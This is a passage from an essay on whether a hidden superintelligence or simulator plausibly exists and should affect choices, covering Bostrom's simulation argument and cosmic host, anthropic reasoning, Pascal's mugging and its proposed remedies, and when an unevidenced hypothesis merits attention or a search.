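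Bostrom replies that a simulator has to fool only the people inside. It could leave the Earth's interior almost blank and make up a plausible reading whenever a detector should record a neutrino, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their memory or go back and run the scene again. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, and *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that Vazza doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza's calculation is good evidence against a faithful copy of the Earth running in a universe like ours. It is much weaker evidence against an imitation that needs little computing power, and the same computing power could run far more of these imitations than faithful copies.

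*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and claims that a simulated universe is logically impossible. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, so no computer could reproduce the universe those truths describe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that such truths limit what we can know about a system but need not stop a computer from running it. In the Game of Life, for example, no program can predict for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game one step at a time. To rule out simulation, someone would have to show that nature does things no computer can.

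*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists other possible traces, including rounding errors in the laws of physics and shortcuts that save computing power. Bostrom gives little weight to individual reports of "glitches", because hallucinations, faulty memories and fraud would produce them whether or not we lived in a simulation. He says it would be convincing if a window popped up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation and a link to further information, but only a simulator who wanted us to know would provide that. The tests can therefore detect a simulator that is careless or wants to be found, but not a capable one that prefers to stay hidden.

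### Is a simulator a god?

Will Newsome, a LessWrong contributor, asked why people there took the simulation argument seriously but still called themselves atheists and often scorned theism. By theism he meant the possibility that some kind of agent created this universe, not belief in the God of the Bible. He thought they were being inconsistent, or perhaps just showing which group they belonged to.

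Most of the replies were about whether a simulator should be called a god. Several people said that a simulator would be a powerful alien, not a god. Nobody would feel obliged to worship a student in another universe who had made ours for a homework assignment. Others reserved the word "god" for a mind that isn't made of simpler parts, whereas a simulator would have evolved or been built. On the other side, one reader pointed out that the Greek gods were part of nature too. Another said they were technically a theist, because they thought a simulation was likely, but told people they were an atheist to avoid giving the wrong impression. Newsome later added that "theism" was the wrong word for what he had in mind.

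Newsome's charge is still partly right if we set the word aside. The probability that someone made our world can't be lower than the probability that we live in a simulation. So a person who gives a simulation one chance in three can't also be 99% sure that nobody made the world. They can still be 99% sure that nothing supernatural made it, which is what most of the people he criticised seem to have meant.

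The problem of evil and God's silence are also much stronger objections to a perfectly good and loving creator than to a simulator who might be indifferent or cruel.

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) makes the broader claim that it is incoherent to trust that humanity has a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Bostrom's simulation argument doesn't support this. It creates a conflict only for someone who expects our descendants to run enormous numbers of ancestor-simulations and is also confident of not being in one. A person can consistently expect superhuman descendants who run few or no such simulations.

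### The cosmic host

The same essay cites Bostrom's newer draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), as support. Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the agent or agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, across everything that exists. They might be simulators, galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligences or gods, and they might cooperate, ignore one another or fight. He concludes that a cosmic host probably exists and that we may have reason to respect its norms.

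He has several reasons for thinking that it exists. We might live in a simulation, which would have at least one simulator. Space might be infinite, as it would be if it is uniform, doesn't curve back on itself and isn't joined up in some unusual way. It would then contain infinitely many civilisations, some extremely advanced. Some theories of physics also imply a vast number of other universes. He adds the supernatural beings of various religions, and the superintelligences that humans may create in future.

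These reasons support different conclusions. If space is infinite, it is hard to deny that a superintelligence exists *somewhere*, because anything with a fixed chance of arising, however small, will almost certainly arise in infinitely many places. In this case, an argument from physics can make an unseen superintelligence likely. But nearly all of these superintelligences would be too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom thinks it very far from certain that the observable universe contains even one other civilisation. Infinite space gives us no reason to think that a superintelligence is nearby, is hiding or has any influence here. The simulation argument is the only non-religious reason on his list for thinking that one already has power over us. Superintelligences that we build later would belong to the host, but they cannot be hiding now because they do not exist yet.

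*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced minds want and whether they come to think alike. This objection applies mostly to Bostrom's claims about shared norms, since agents can exist without agreeing on anything.

### Counting observers

One more item on Bostrom's list is a rule of reasoning, the Self-Indication Assumption. It treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number:

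new odds = old odds × (observers if H₁ is true / observers if H₂ is true)

Kipping puts the probability that we are simulated at just under 50%, treating our existence as equally probable whether or not anyone runs simulations. Suppose that if anyone does, there are a million simulated worlds, each with as many people as the original. The Self-Indication Assumption then favours the hypothesis that someone runs simulations by about a million to one, which raises the probability that we are simulated to more than 99.999%.

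Bostrom rejects the rule, and the standard objection to it is a thought experiment from his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The theories are otherwise equally plausible, and the physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

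That is about 40 bits of evidence, and the philosopher got all of it from argument alone. If the physicists did the experiment anyway and the result favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the larger one a million times more likely. When one theory implies infinitely many observers and its rival a finite number, the rule makes the infinite universe certain, and no experiment could count against it.

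People who accept the rule compare existing to being invited to a party. If a host invites either one person or a thousand from a large crowd, and you are invited, that is good evidence for the larger party. Critics reply that existing is different because there is no actual crowd of possible people waiting to find out whether they will exist. Whoever is right, anyone who uses the rule to argue for a hidden superintelligence must also accept the philosopher's conclusion.

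Other ways of counting observers can support the opposite conclusion. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist. Pereira takes the group to be all conscious beings. Since other animals vastly outnumber humans, he weights each mind by how much consciousness it has. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

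Pereira argues that people will probably never create conscious superintelligent machines. If they did, he expects that there would be many such machines, or a single enormous one, and that they would contain nearly all the consciousness there ever is. Human minds would then be extremely untypical, whereas he thinks we should expect to be fairly typical.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the rule, starting from even odds in each case. The calculation for Pereira's argument assumes that humans have all the consciousness if nobody builds a superintelligence, and one millionth of it if somebody does.

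| Question | Without the Self-Indication Assumption | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Are we in one of a million simulated worlds? | Just under 50% | Over 99.999% |
| Will there be a conscious superintelligence? | About 1 in a million | 50% |

In the second row, the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds of the future with superintelligence by a million, because that future contains a million times as much consciousness. Finding that you are human then divides the odds by the same amount, so they return to where they started. Neither row includes any observation of a superintelligence, yet choosing between rules that philosophers still dispute can change the answer by a factor of about two in one row and half a million in the other.

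Pereira's conclusion also depends on which observers we count. If we count only humans, finding that you are human is no evidence about machines. He notes that his argument also counts against superintelligent aliens being common, but it is weak against a single hidden agent. If one machine had as much consciousness as all humans combined, half of all consciousness would still be human, so finding yourself human would only halve the odds that the machine exists. If the machine had no consciousness, finding yourself human would not change those odds.

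## Should a tiny chance of a very powerful agent change what we do?

A hidden superintelligence could matter to our choices, however unlikely it is, if enough is at stake. People usually combine probabilities with stakes by calculating *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an act has one chance in a trillion of earning a reward worth 10¹⁵ units from a hidden agent, and the alternative is a certain gain of 1 unit. The act has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 units, so it looks a thousand times better than the certain gain, even though it will almost certainly earn nothing.

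A sceptic might lower the probability to one in a quintillion, which reduces the expected value to 0.001. But a believer can bring it back to 1,000 by imagining a reward a million times larger. Evidence restricts the probabilities we can reasonably use much more than it restricts the rewards people can imagine.

### From the wager to the mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists. If God does exist, believers gain infinite happiness, and if he doesn't, they lose only something finite. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so on this reasoning it doesn't matter how unlikely God is.

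Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal’s Mugging* shows that the problem arises even when the stakes are finite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the mugger's number is vastly larger still. But a short program can compute it, so a prior based on description length, like Solomonoff's, gives the threat a probability that is tiny but not nearly small enough to offset the number of people. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that made its decisions this way might let such threats override everything else, though a person would dismiss them.

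Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the idea into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values the money in the wallet at one happy day. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 days in exchange for one. He can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

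Pascal could wait to hear the mugger's promise before estimating the chance that he would keep it. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal thinks he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger can't win just by promising more.

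In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have Pascal assign lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise has an expected value above a millionth of a day. The mugger then claims that for every offer of x days he might make, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same offer. The sum of Pascal's expected gains over all the offers he might receive now grows without limit. He can make it finite again by choosing probabilities that fall even faster, but the mugger asks what reason he has for choosing them, apart from wanting to keep his wallet.

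Hiller and Hasan also point out that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's story. If a man without powers is a hundred times as likely to ask for the wallet as a being who has them, the request lowers the odds that the mugger has powers by a factor of 100. The same reasoning applies to anyone who claims that a hidden superintelligence wants your savings. But a mugger who can name any reward can still offset the lower odds by promising a larger one.

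### Do opposite agents cancel?

A common reply to the wager is that Pascal considered only one god. There might also be a "Professor God", as Yudkowsky calls him, who lets only atheists into heaven. The same reply works for a hidden superintelligence, such as the one imagined in *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* that rewards people for making paperclips. Another agent might punish them for every paperclip. Let p₊ be the probability that making paperclips earns a reward worth V, and p₋ the probability that it brings an equally large punishment. Then

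expected value of making paperclips = (p₊ − p₋) × V

If the two probabilities are equal, the expected value is zero, however large V is. If they are only roughly equal, even a slight difference gives a strong reason to act when V is large enough. The table shows how closely they would have to match if both are about one in a trillion.

| Size of the reward or punishment | Difference between the probabilities that leaves an expected value of 1 unit |
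|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁸ | one part in a million |
| 10³⁰ | one part in 10¹⁸ |

Yudkowsky worried that differences like these would dominate an AI's choices. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* similarly says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances of infinite value cancelled exactly in every case. One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause endless suffering in some world outside ours, but nothing makes this more likely than the opposite. Another answered that the mugger is different because he has told us what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance.

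Hiller and Hasan argue that remote possibilities cancel out in some cases but not others. The mugger mentions only the chance that Pascal will be richly rewarded for handing over his wallet. Someone might reward him just as richly for keeping it, and he has no reason to think this less likely. Other chances, however small, don't cancel because we know which way our choices affect them. Moving away from the mugger makes Pascal less likely to be knocked out, and an unnecessary car journey is more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it.

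We don't know this about paperclips. A prior based on description length wouldn't help, because description length depends on the programming language. If "rewards paperclips" is one bit shorter than "punishes paperclips" in one language, the rewarding agent gets twice the probability, but another language might reverse this.

Cancellation is therefore reasonable here, though nobody can show that it is exact. It is also reasonable for a more appealing suggestion in the LessWrong thread, where one commenter recalled the futurist Ray Kurzweil's remark that, if we live in a simulation, our best hope of not being switched off is to avoid being boring. A simulator might instead want to study ordinary life and end any run that becomes too strange.

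### Penalising claims of vast influence

An encyclopaedia article, also called *Pascal's mugging*, quotes a comment on Yudkowsky's post in which the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different answer. If one person's decision determines what happens to N people, few of those people can be in that person's position. A story that puts *you* there should therefore lose probability in proportion to N. If the story would otherwise have a probability of p, the expected number of lives at stake is

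(p / N) × N = p

The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because N cancels out. This approach gives a reason for the probability to fall, so it is less arbitrary than choosing a probability function because it keeps you from paying.

The argument works best when the stakes are other people's lives. Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ days of life to Pascal himself, so the argument would have to count days instead of people. Pascal would meet the mugger on only one of the days he might live.

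Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might rule out hypotheses that deserve serious consideration. The penalty does little harm at ordinary scales. A president whose decisions affect 100 million people would need about 27 bits of evidence to overcome it, and the office, the staff and the daily news provide far more. The penalty for affecting 10¹⁵ people is about 50 bits. No evidence a human could take in would overcome the penalty for the mugger's number, even if the mugger split the sky open and showed you the people he was threatening.

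The penalty also depends on disputed rules about counting observers. The Self-Indication Assumption makes a world with N times as many people N times as likely, which exactly offsets the penalty. So someone who uses that assumption to argue that we live in a simulation can't also use Hanson's penalty against the mugger.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler approach would be to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports that the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this rule in 2019. He called it "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to deal with a coin game with an infinite expected payout. With a threshold of one in a billion, for example, we could ignore the agent that has one chance in a trillion of rewarding us.

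But the rule of ignoring probabilities below a threshold depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the chance that some hidden agent will reward paperclips is one in a million, which is above the threshold. If we list 10,000 equally likely kinds of agent, each has a probability of one in 10 billion and we can ignore them all. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example with a much larger probability. An offer of a 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely. Someone who applied the threshold to each one separately would see no value in the offer.

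They suggest a better version, called *tail discounting*. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as a given one, and counts those outcomes as extreme if the total is below the threshold. It does the same for the worst outcomes, and uses extreme outcomes only to break ties. This solves the problem of dividing up the possibilities, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, either lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs determine the choice or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

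A threshold also needs to apply to the right unit. If a car journey carries a one in a million risk of a serious crash, someone who applies a threshold of one in 100,000 to each journey would never wear a seatbelt. Over 50,000 journeys, however, the risk is about 5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends wearing a seatbelt to reduce the overall risk, but denies that this justifies sacrificing anything at all for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

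Monton's main reason for his rule is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same bet many times, because wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets with one chance in a trillion. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that this is less convincing in ethics, where what matters is how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of countless people. If they all take such bets, some will eventually pay off.

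Wilkinson's reply applies only to independent bets, and bets on a single hidden agent all depend on whether that agent exists. If eight billion people each made an independent bet with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the chance that anyone won would be less than 1%. But if they all make paperclips for the same supposed agent, they all win or all lose. More people making paperclips would not make the agent more likely to exist, so the gains could not average out however many people took part.

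### Capping the stakes

Expected value also stops favouring the mugger if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If no outcome can count for more than a billion units, a one in a trillion chance of any reward is worth at most 0.001 units, however many happy days the mugger promises. Economists often use a *utility function* to turn amounts of money, lives or happiness into numbers that measure how much they should count in a decision. The function is bounded if it levels off below some maximum.

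A bound on value is harder to accept for lives than for money. A billionaire has little use for another thousand pounds, but saving someone from a fire seems just as important whether or not a billion other people are already safe. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, with a bound on total value, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could become trivial because many wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson similarly objects that rejecting tiny chances of vast value could make our choices depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, in which case we may need to study Egyptology before deciding whom to help today.

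This is especially awkward for someone who thinks space may be infinite and contain countless advanced civilisations. We could never affect or observe most of them, but how well they were doing could determine how much our actions mattered.

### What every rule costs

Beckstead and Thomas show why it is so hard to find a rule without such problems. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he keeps offering to multiply the number of years by ten for another 0.1% cut in the probability. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years but less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting them, and you die that night.

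Any general rule for such choices has to accept at least one of these costs:

- It is *reckless*, and gives up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better.
- It is *timid*, and sometimes refuses an unlimited increase in the payoff to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- It is *non-transitive*, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

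Beckstead and Thomas challenge timidity, which may look like the obvious choice, with an example that starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would surely be an improvement if, when this gamble succeeded, it saved 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. Repeating the change 1,000 times, multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller number each time, gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. If every step was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the first. But a theory that is timid about saving lives might not rank it higher, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

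Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls *fanaticism*. In one of his examples, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He admits choosing the research seems absurd, but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he mentions, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

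He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either that multiplying every payoff by the same number can change which option is better, or that a minute change in probability can matter more than any change in the payoff. He finds both harder to believe than fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three options, and point out that reckless theories prefer the tiniest chance of an infinite reward to any finite certainty.

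These arguments make it difficult to dismiss fanaticism just because it sounds foolish. But Wilkinson's donor knows which charity offers the chance of infinitely many lives, while someone who wants to please a hidden superintelligence doesn't know whether to make paperclips or avoid them. Even a fanatic needs a reason to think that one act is more likely than the other to bring the enormous reward. Barrett worries that fanatics would spend their lives looking for the slightest such reason. This is a serious objection to fanaticism, but it doesn't provide a reason to make paperclips.

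### Does "not at all" follow?

The first reply in the LessWrong thread concluded that a hidden superintelligence should affect our choices "not at all". A negligible probability isn't enough to establish that, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of a payoff of a quadrillion still has an expected value of 1,000. A better argument is that possible agents vary endlessly, so for each one that would reward an act, there is another that would punish it, and we have no evidence about which is more likely.

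This argument applies to acts that make sense only if a particular kind of agent exists, such as making paperclips or praying to a simulator, and not to precautions we have other reasons to take. Protecting a computer network from human criminals is worthwhile even if no superintelligence exists, and it might also obstruct one that was trying to break in. But this possibility shouldn't greatly increase what we spend on security. Vast stakes wouldn't by themselves justify spending much more, because the effect again depends on what the agent wants. Better security might stop a hostile agent, provoke an indifferent one or obstruct a helpful one.

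Small probabilities can still guide our choices when we know which way our actions push. For example, one vote very rarely decides an election, but the voter knows which candidate it helps. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger claims no magic powers but relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it. This challenge is harder to answer because we may have real evidence about which actions help. People who work to prevent disasters from future AI can also point to existing systems and ways they might fail, so their case doesn't depend on a superintelligence already hiding.

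### Learning what an agent wants

Evidence that a hidden agent exists would not be enough to guide our choices. Suppose astronomers found a strange signal that gave ten bits of evidence for an agent. The probability of an agent that rewards paperclips might rise from one in a trillion to about one in a billion, but the probability of one that punishes them would rise by the same factor. The signal would help us choose only if it were more likely to come from an agent that wants paperclips than from one that hates them.

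A message asking for paperclips might pass this test, but a deceptive agent or a human prankster could send the same message. As in Pascal's mugging, if the message made the rewarding agent even slightly more likely than the punishing one, anyone who simply maximised expected value would have to obey it whenever the promised reward was large enough.

A better standard is to require evidence that would justify the act at ordinary stakes, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether fanaticism is right. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each toss a coin, and those who get heads make paperclips for a year. The two groups don't differ systematically at the start, so those who get tails show how people fare without making paperclips. If the paperclip makers had far better luck, and a repeat with new volunteers gave the same result, making paperclips would be reasonable even before anyone could explain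 why it worked. But even if each paperclip reliably brought £10, that would be very weak evidence that making more could bring eternal life.

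## Does an idea with no evidence deserve attention?

Someone who refuses to serve a hypothetical hidden superintelligence may still wonder whether to spend time thinking about it or money looking for it. Yudkowsky argues in *Privileging the Hypothesis* that an idea needs evidence before it deserves even thinking about.

### The murder in Largeville

Yudkowsky imagines a stabbing that left no witnesses or fingerprints in Largeville, a town of a million people. A detective admits that no evidence points to anyone in particular, then suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane because he could have done it. Yudkowsky calls this mistake privileging the hypothesis. Even without accusing Mortimer, the detective has picked him out of a million people for no reason.

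Yudkowsky shows how much evidence the detective has skipped by comparing the search for the truth to a search for a diamond in one of a billion boxes, using detectors that each provide one bit of evidence. It takes about 27 bits to narrow the boxes down to ten good candidates, and only about 4 more to have better than even odds of choosing the right one. Nearly nine tenths of the evidence therefore goes into finding the candidates. The first 27 bits raise the right box's probability from one in a billion to about 12%, and the last 4 raise it to about 68%. In Largeville, even odds would take about 20 bits, and a detective who puts Mortimer on a list of ten suspects has skipped nearly 17 of those bits.

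Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who raises an idea should already have evidence for it. The evidence could be an informant's tip that no court would accept, but it has to implicate Mortimer specifically. More complicated ideas need more evidence, because each part needs its own support. So a reason to think about aliens isn't enough reason to think about aliens hiding from us in our solar system.

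### How attention turns into belief

Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect, and only one of the three, Mortimer, has brown hair. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the crime scene, and the police decide that Mortimer did it. If 400,000 of Largeville's million people have brown hair, the report raises the probability that Mortimer is guilty only from one in a million to one in 400,000. He looks guilty because he is the only suspect who fits the report, but the detectives had no evidence for naming him in the first place.

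According to Yudkowsky, people treat any idea they are thinking about as a serious possibility, and count any problem with the alternatives in its favour. When there are very many possible answers, he writes, "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence". People also treat doubts about the details of an ordinary explanation as support for an extraordinary one. For example, astronomers might not know which kind of dusty galaxy is making a star seem to give off too much infrared, but that uncertainty is about natural causes and doesn't favour a Dyson sphere.

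One of Yudkowsky's examples is more contentious. He accuses physicists of privileging the idea that a quantum measurement has a single outcome, which he thinks no evidence supports. Many physicists would reply that they see a single outcome every time, although the theory he prefers also predicts that experience. People can therefore accept his rule and still disagree about which ideas it rules out.

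Psychologists have found some support for his account of attention. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments, reports that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it could account for the evidence. The psychologist Edward Hirt and a co-author describe research in which merely giving people a future event to think about made it seem more likely to them.

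In three studies, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and her colleagues found that people preferred to investigate hypotheses they rated as good explanations. This preference remained after the researchers accounted for how probable people thought the hypotheses were.

If Koehler is right, a hidden superintelligence is especially risky to think about, because an agent that can do almost anything could explain almost any event. One precaution is to spend as long imagining how an event could have happened without such an agent as imagining how the agent could have caused it. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the event is in both cases.

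### Is it really a mistake?

A perfectly rational detective could consider Mortimer, give him a probability of one in a million and move on to the next name. Considering a possibility is not a logical error, so it is fair to object to Yudkowsky's word "fallacy". Some of the harm seems to come from human bias, but even an unbiased detective has limited time. A minute's thought about each resident of Largeville would take about eight working years, so the detective needs a way to choose where to start.

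Machines can also make mistakes when their list of possibilities is badly chosen. An automated telephone service that recognises only a few phrases may match a caller's unexpected words to the nearest one. Any reasoner who starts with a short list will make similar mistakes unless they reserve some probability for ideas that aren't on it.

A hunch can be evidence even if the person who has it doesn't know where it came from. If one in a hundred of a detective's past hunches turned out to be right, then a person the detective names on a hunch has about a 1% probability of being the culprit. In a city of a million people, that is 10,000 times the probability for a randomly chosen resident, so the hunch provides about 13 bits of evidence.

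The American philosopher C.S. Peirce argued in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) that inquiry often depends on an instinct for guessing the right hypothesis. There may be countless possible hypotheses, and disproving one can take several able people their whole working lives. Unless people can guess right before trying very many, he thought, they might as well give up. He saw good evidence of such an instinct about how mechanical forces act and about how humans and some other animals think and feel.

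A hidden superintelligence would be a mind very different from those that people have learned to understand. People all over the world have also believed in hidden gods and spirits, and many of these beliefs contradict each other, so they can't all be true. If people tend to suspect hidden agents whether or not there are any, then someone thinking of a hidden superintelligence before there is evidence for one gives us very little reason to believe it exists.

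Yudkowsky goes further in *Einstein's Arrogance*, suggesting that someone with enough evidence to think of the right theory usually has enough to be fairly sure of it. A person needs at least 27 bits of evidence to be more than 50% confident in the right one of 100 million hypotheses. A LessWrong reply, *the history of light*, argues that Yudkowsky's claim was true only in theoretical physics between about 1915 and 1975, when mathematical constraints ruled out most possible theories.

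People in other fields have had good ideas on much thinner evidence. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) discusses Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which they proposed when most research favoured acid as the cause. John Dalton's theory of atoms had serious problems and faced a rival theory that had gathered support for a century. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift could explain matching fossils and coastlines on different continents but was far from established. All three theories were worth working on before there was enough evidence to believe them.

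But these scientists had some evidence, though it was slim, and there is none for a hidden superintelligence. They are also famous because they turned out to be right. *They laughed at Galileo*, a post on a University of Richmond blog, says that lone geniuses almost never overturn scientific orthodoxy after years of ridicule, and that Wegener is about the only modern example its author can think of. The cases show that it would be a mistake to require strong evidence before paying attention to an idea, but they don't show that an idea with no evidence deserves attention.

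### Pursuing an idea without believing it

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished the *context of acceptance*, in which scientists decide which theory to treat as true, from the *context of pursuit*, in which they decide what to work on. Marshall and Warren faced the second kind of decision. If scientists worked only on well-supported theories, no new theory could gain support. An idea is *pursuit-worthy* if it merits investigation, whether or not anyone should believe it yet.

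Laudan thought it was always rational to pursue the line of research that was solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new idea has no record to judge, so Laudan's rule can't explain why the first scientists should work on it. The zoo hypothesis is old enough to have a record, but a lack of nearby aliens still explains the same observations equally well.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that being worth pursuing is not just a lesser degree of being worth believing. If it were, scientists would always pursue the best-established theory, which misses the point of pursuit. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, argues that we should also judge how people come up with hypotheses by whether those hypotheses are worth pursuing. On this view, the detective was wrong to suggest Mortimer because investigating him was a poor use of police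 time. Either evidence against Mortimer or a test that took few resources would have made it a better use.

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce says that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, he would test the quicker one first even if it seemed much less likely. For example, a 5% chance of success in three days is about 1.7% per day, while a 20% chance in thirty days is about 0.7% per day. To a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would say, "I haven't time to make gold." Even in that case, he said, improbability mattered only because it made testing the claim a waste of resources.

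*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops Peirce's approach into a framework for comparing the expected benefits and costs of pursuing an idea. It distinguishes whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is more worthwhile than the alternatives. Fischer adds that an experiment's chance of success depends on both whether the thing exists and whether the experiment could detect it. For a hidden agent, these correspond to the prior probability that it exists and the probability of detecting it if it does.

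### What is a search worth?

If we can put a price on finding the agent, the expected benefit of a search is

prior × detection probability × benefit of finding the agent

Suppose the prior is one in a million, the search has a 10% chance of detecting the agent if it exists, and finding it would be worth a trillion dollars. The expected benefit is 0.000001 × 0.1 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $100,000. On these figures, the search is worth doing if it costs $20,000 but not if it costs $1 million.

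All three figures are guesses, and the result changes enormously with them.

| Figures | Expected benefit of the search |
|---|---|
| As above | $100,000 |
| Prior of one in a billion | $100 |
| Detection probability of 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Benefit of $10 billion | $1,000 |
| All three of these changes | 1 cent |
| Prior of 1 in 10,000, detection probability of 50%, benefit of $10 trillion | $500 million |

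The last two results differ by a factor of 50 billion, although a reasonable person might defend the figures behind either. Forecasts of scientific success are also unreliable over long periods. Fischer reports the philosopher Jamie Shaw's conclusion that reviewers' scores can somewhat predict the success of research for up to about five years, but not beyond.

The benefit is the easiest figure to inflate, as in Pascal's mugging. It should measure how much better off people would be for knowing about the agent. If we could do nothing useful after discovering an immensely powerful agent, the search would mainly satisfy our curiosity. The benefit could be negative if looking for the agent provoked it.

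False alarms also cost money. If a search has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and checking it costs $10 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which cancels the whole benefit in the first row.

The calculation is more reliable for choosing between two searches for the same agent, because the prior and the benefit are the same for both. If neither search raises false alarms, the better choice is the one with the higher detection probability per dollar. People can therefore agree on which search to run first even if their estimates of the probability that the agent exists differ by a factor of a million.

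A search is also easier to justify if it would be useful even without finding an agent. Fischer gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator physicists used to look for the Higgs boson. They had strong theoretical reasons to expect that they would find something else if they didn't find the Higgs. A search for waste heat from alien technology offers no such guarantee, but it can reveal unusual stars and dusty galaxies. If those were worth $2 million to astronomers, the $100,000 from the chance of finding an alien superintelligence would hardly affect the decision.

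Instruments that can detect many kinds of things are particularly useful, because nobody can list every possible discovery in advance. In 1967, astronomers discovered pulsars, stars that appear to send out regular pulses of radio waves, using a British radio telescope with unusually fast recorders that nobody had built for that purpose. For most hidden agents, the easiest search may therefore be to re-examine data that people have already collected for other reasons.

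### Speculating in public

Thinking and writing take far fewer resources than building a telescope, so an idea that doesn't yet justify a search may still deserve a paper. Kent wrote about dangerous aliens and quiet survivors in 2005, but the journal *Science* rejected the article and he put it aside. In 2011 he noticed that Gato-Rivera had published similar ideas, and decided to release his own with a short defence. He thought scientists should sometimes have the courage to share hypotheses they can't test soon or argue for rigorously.

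Kent concedes that his ideas arguably go beyond current science, but he thinks the boundary of science may move. People could eventually test his ideas by searching the cosmos, and could already use models to examine how plausible they are. He also thinks scientists can legitimately reason beyond what they can currently observe, as long as they say so and explain the limits of their arguments.

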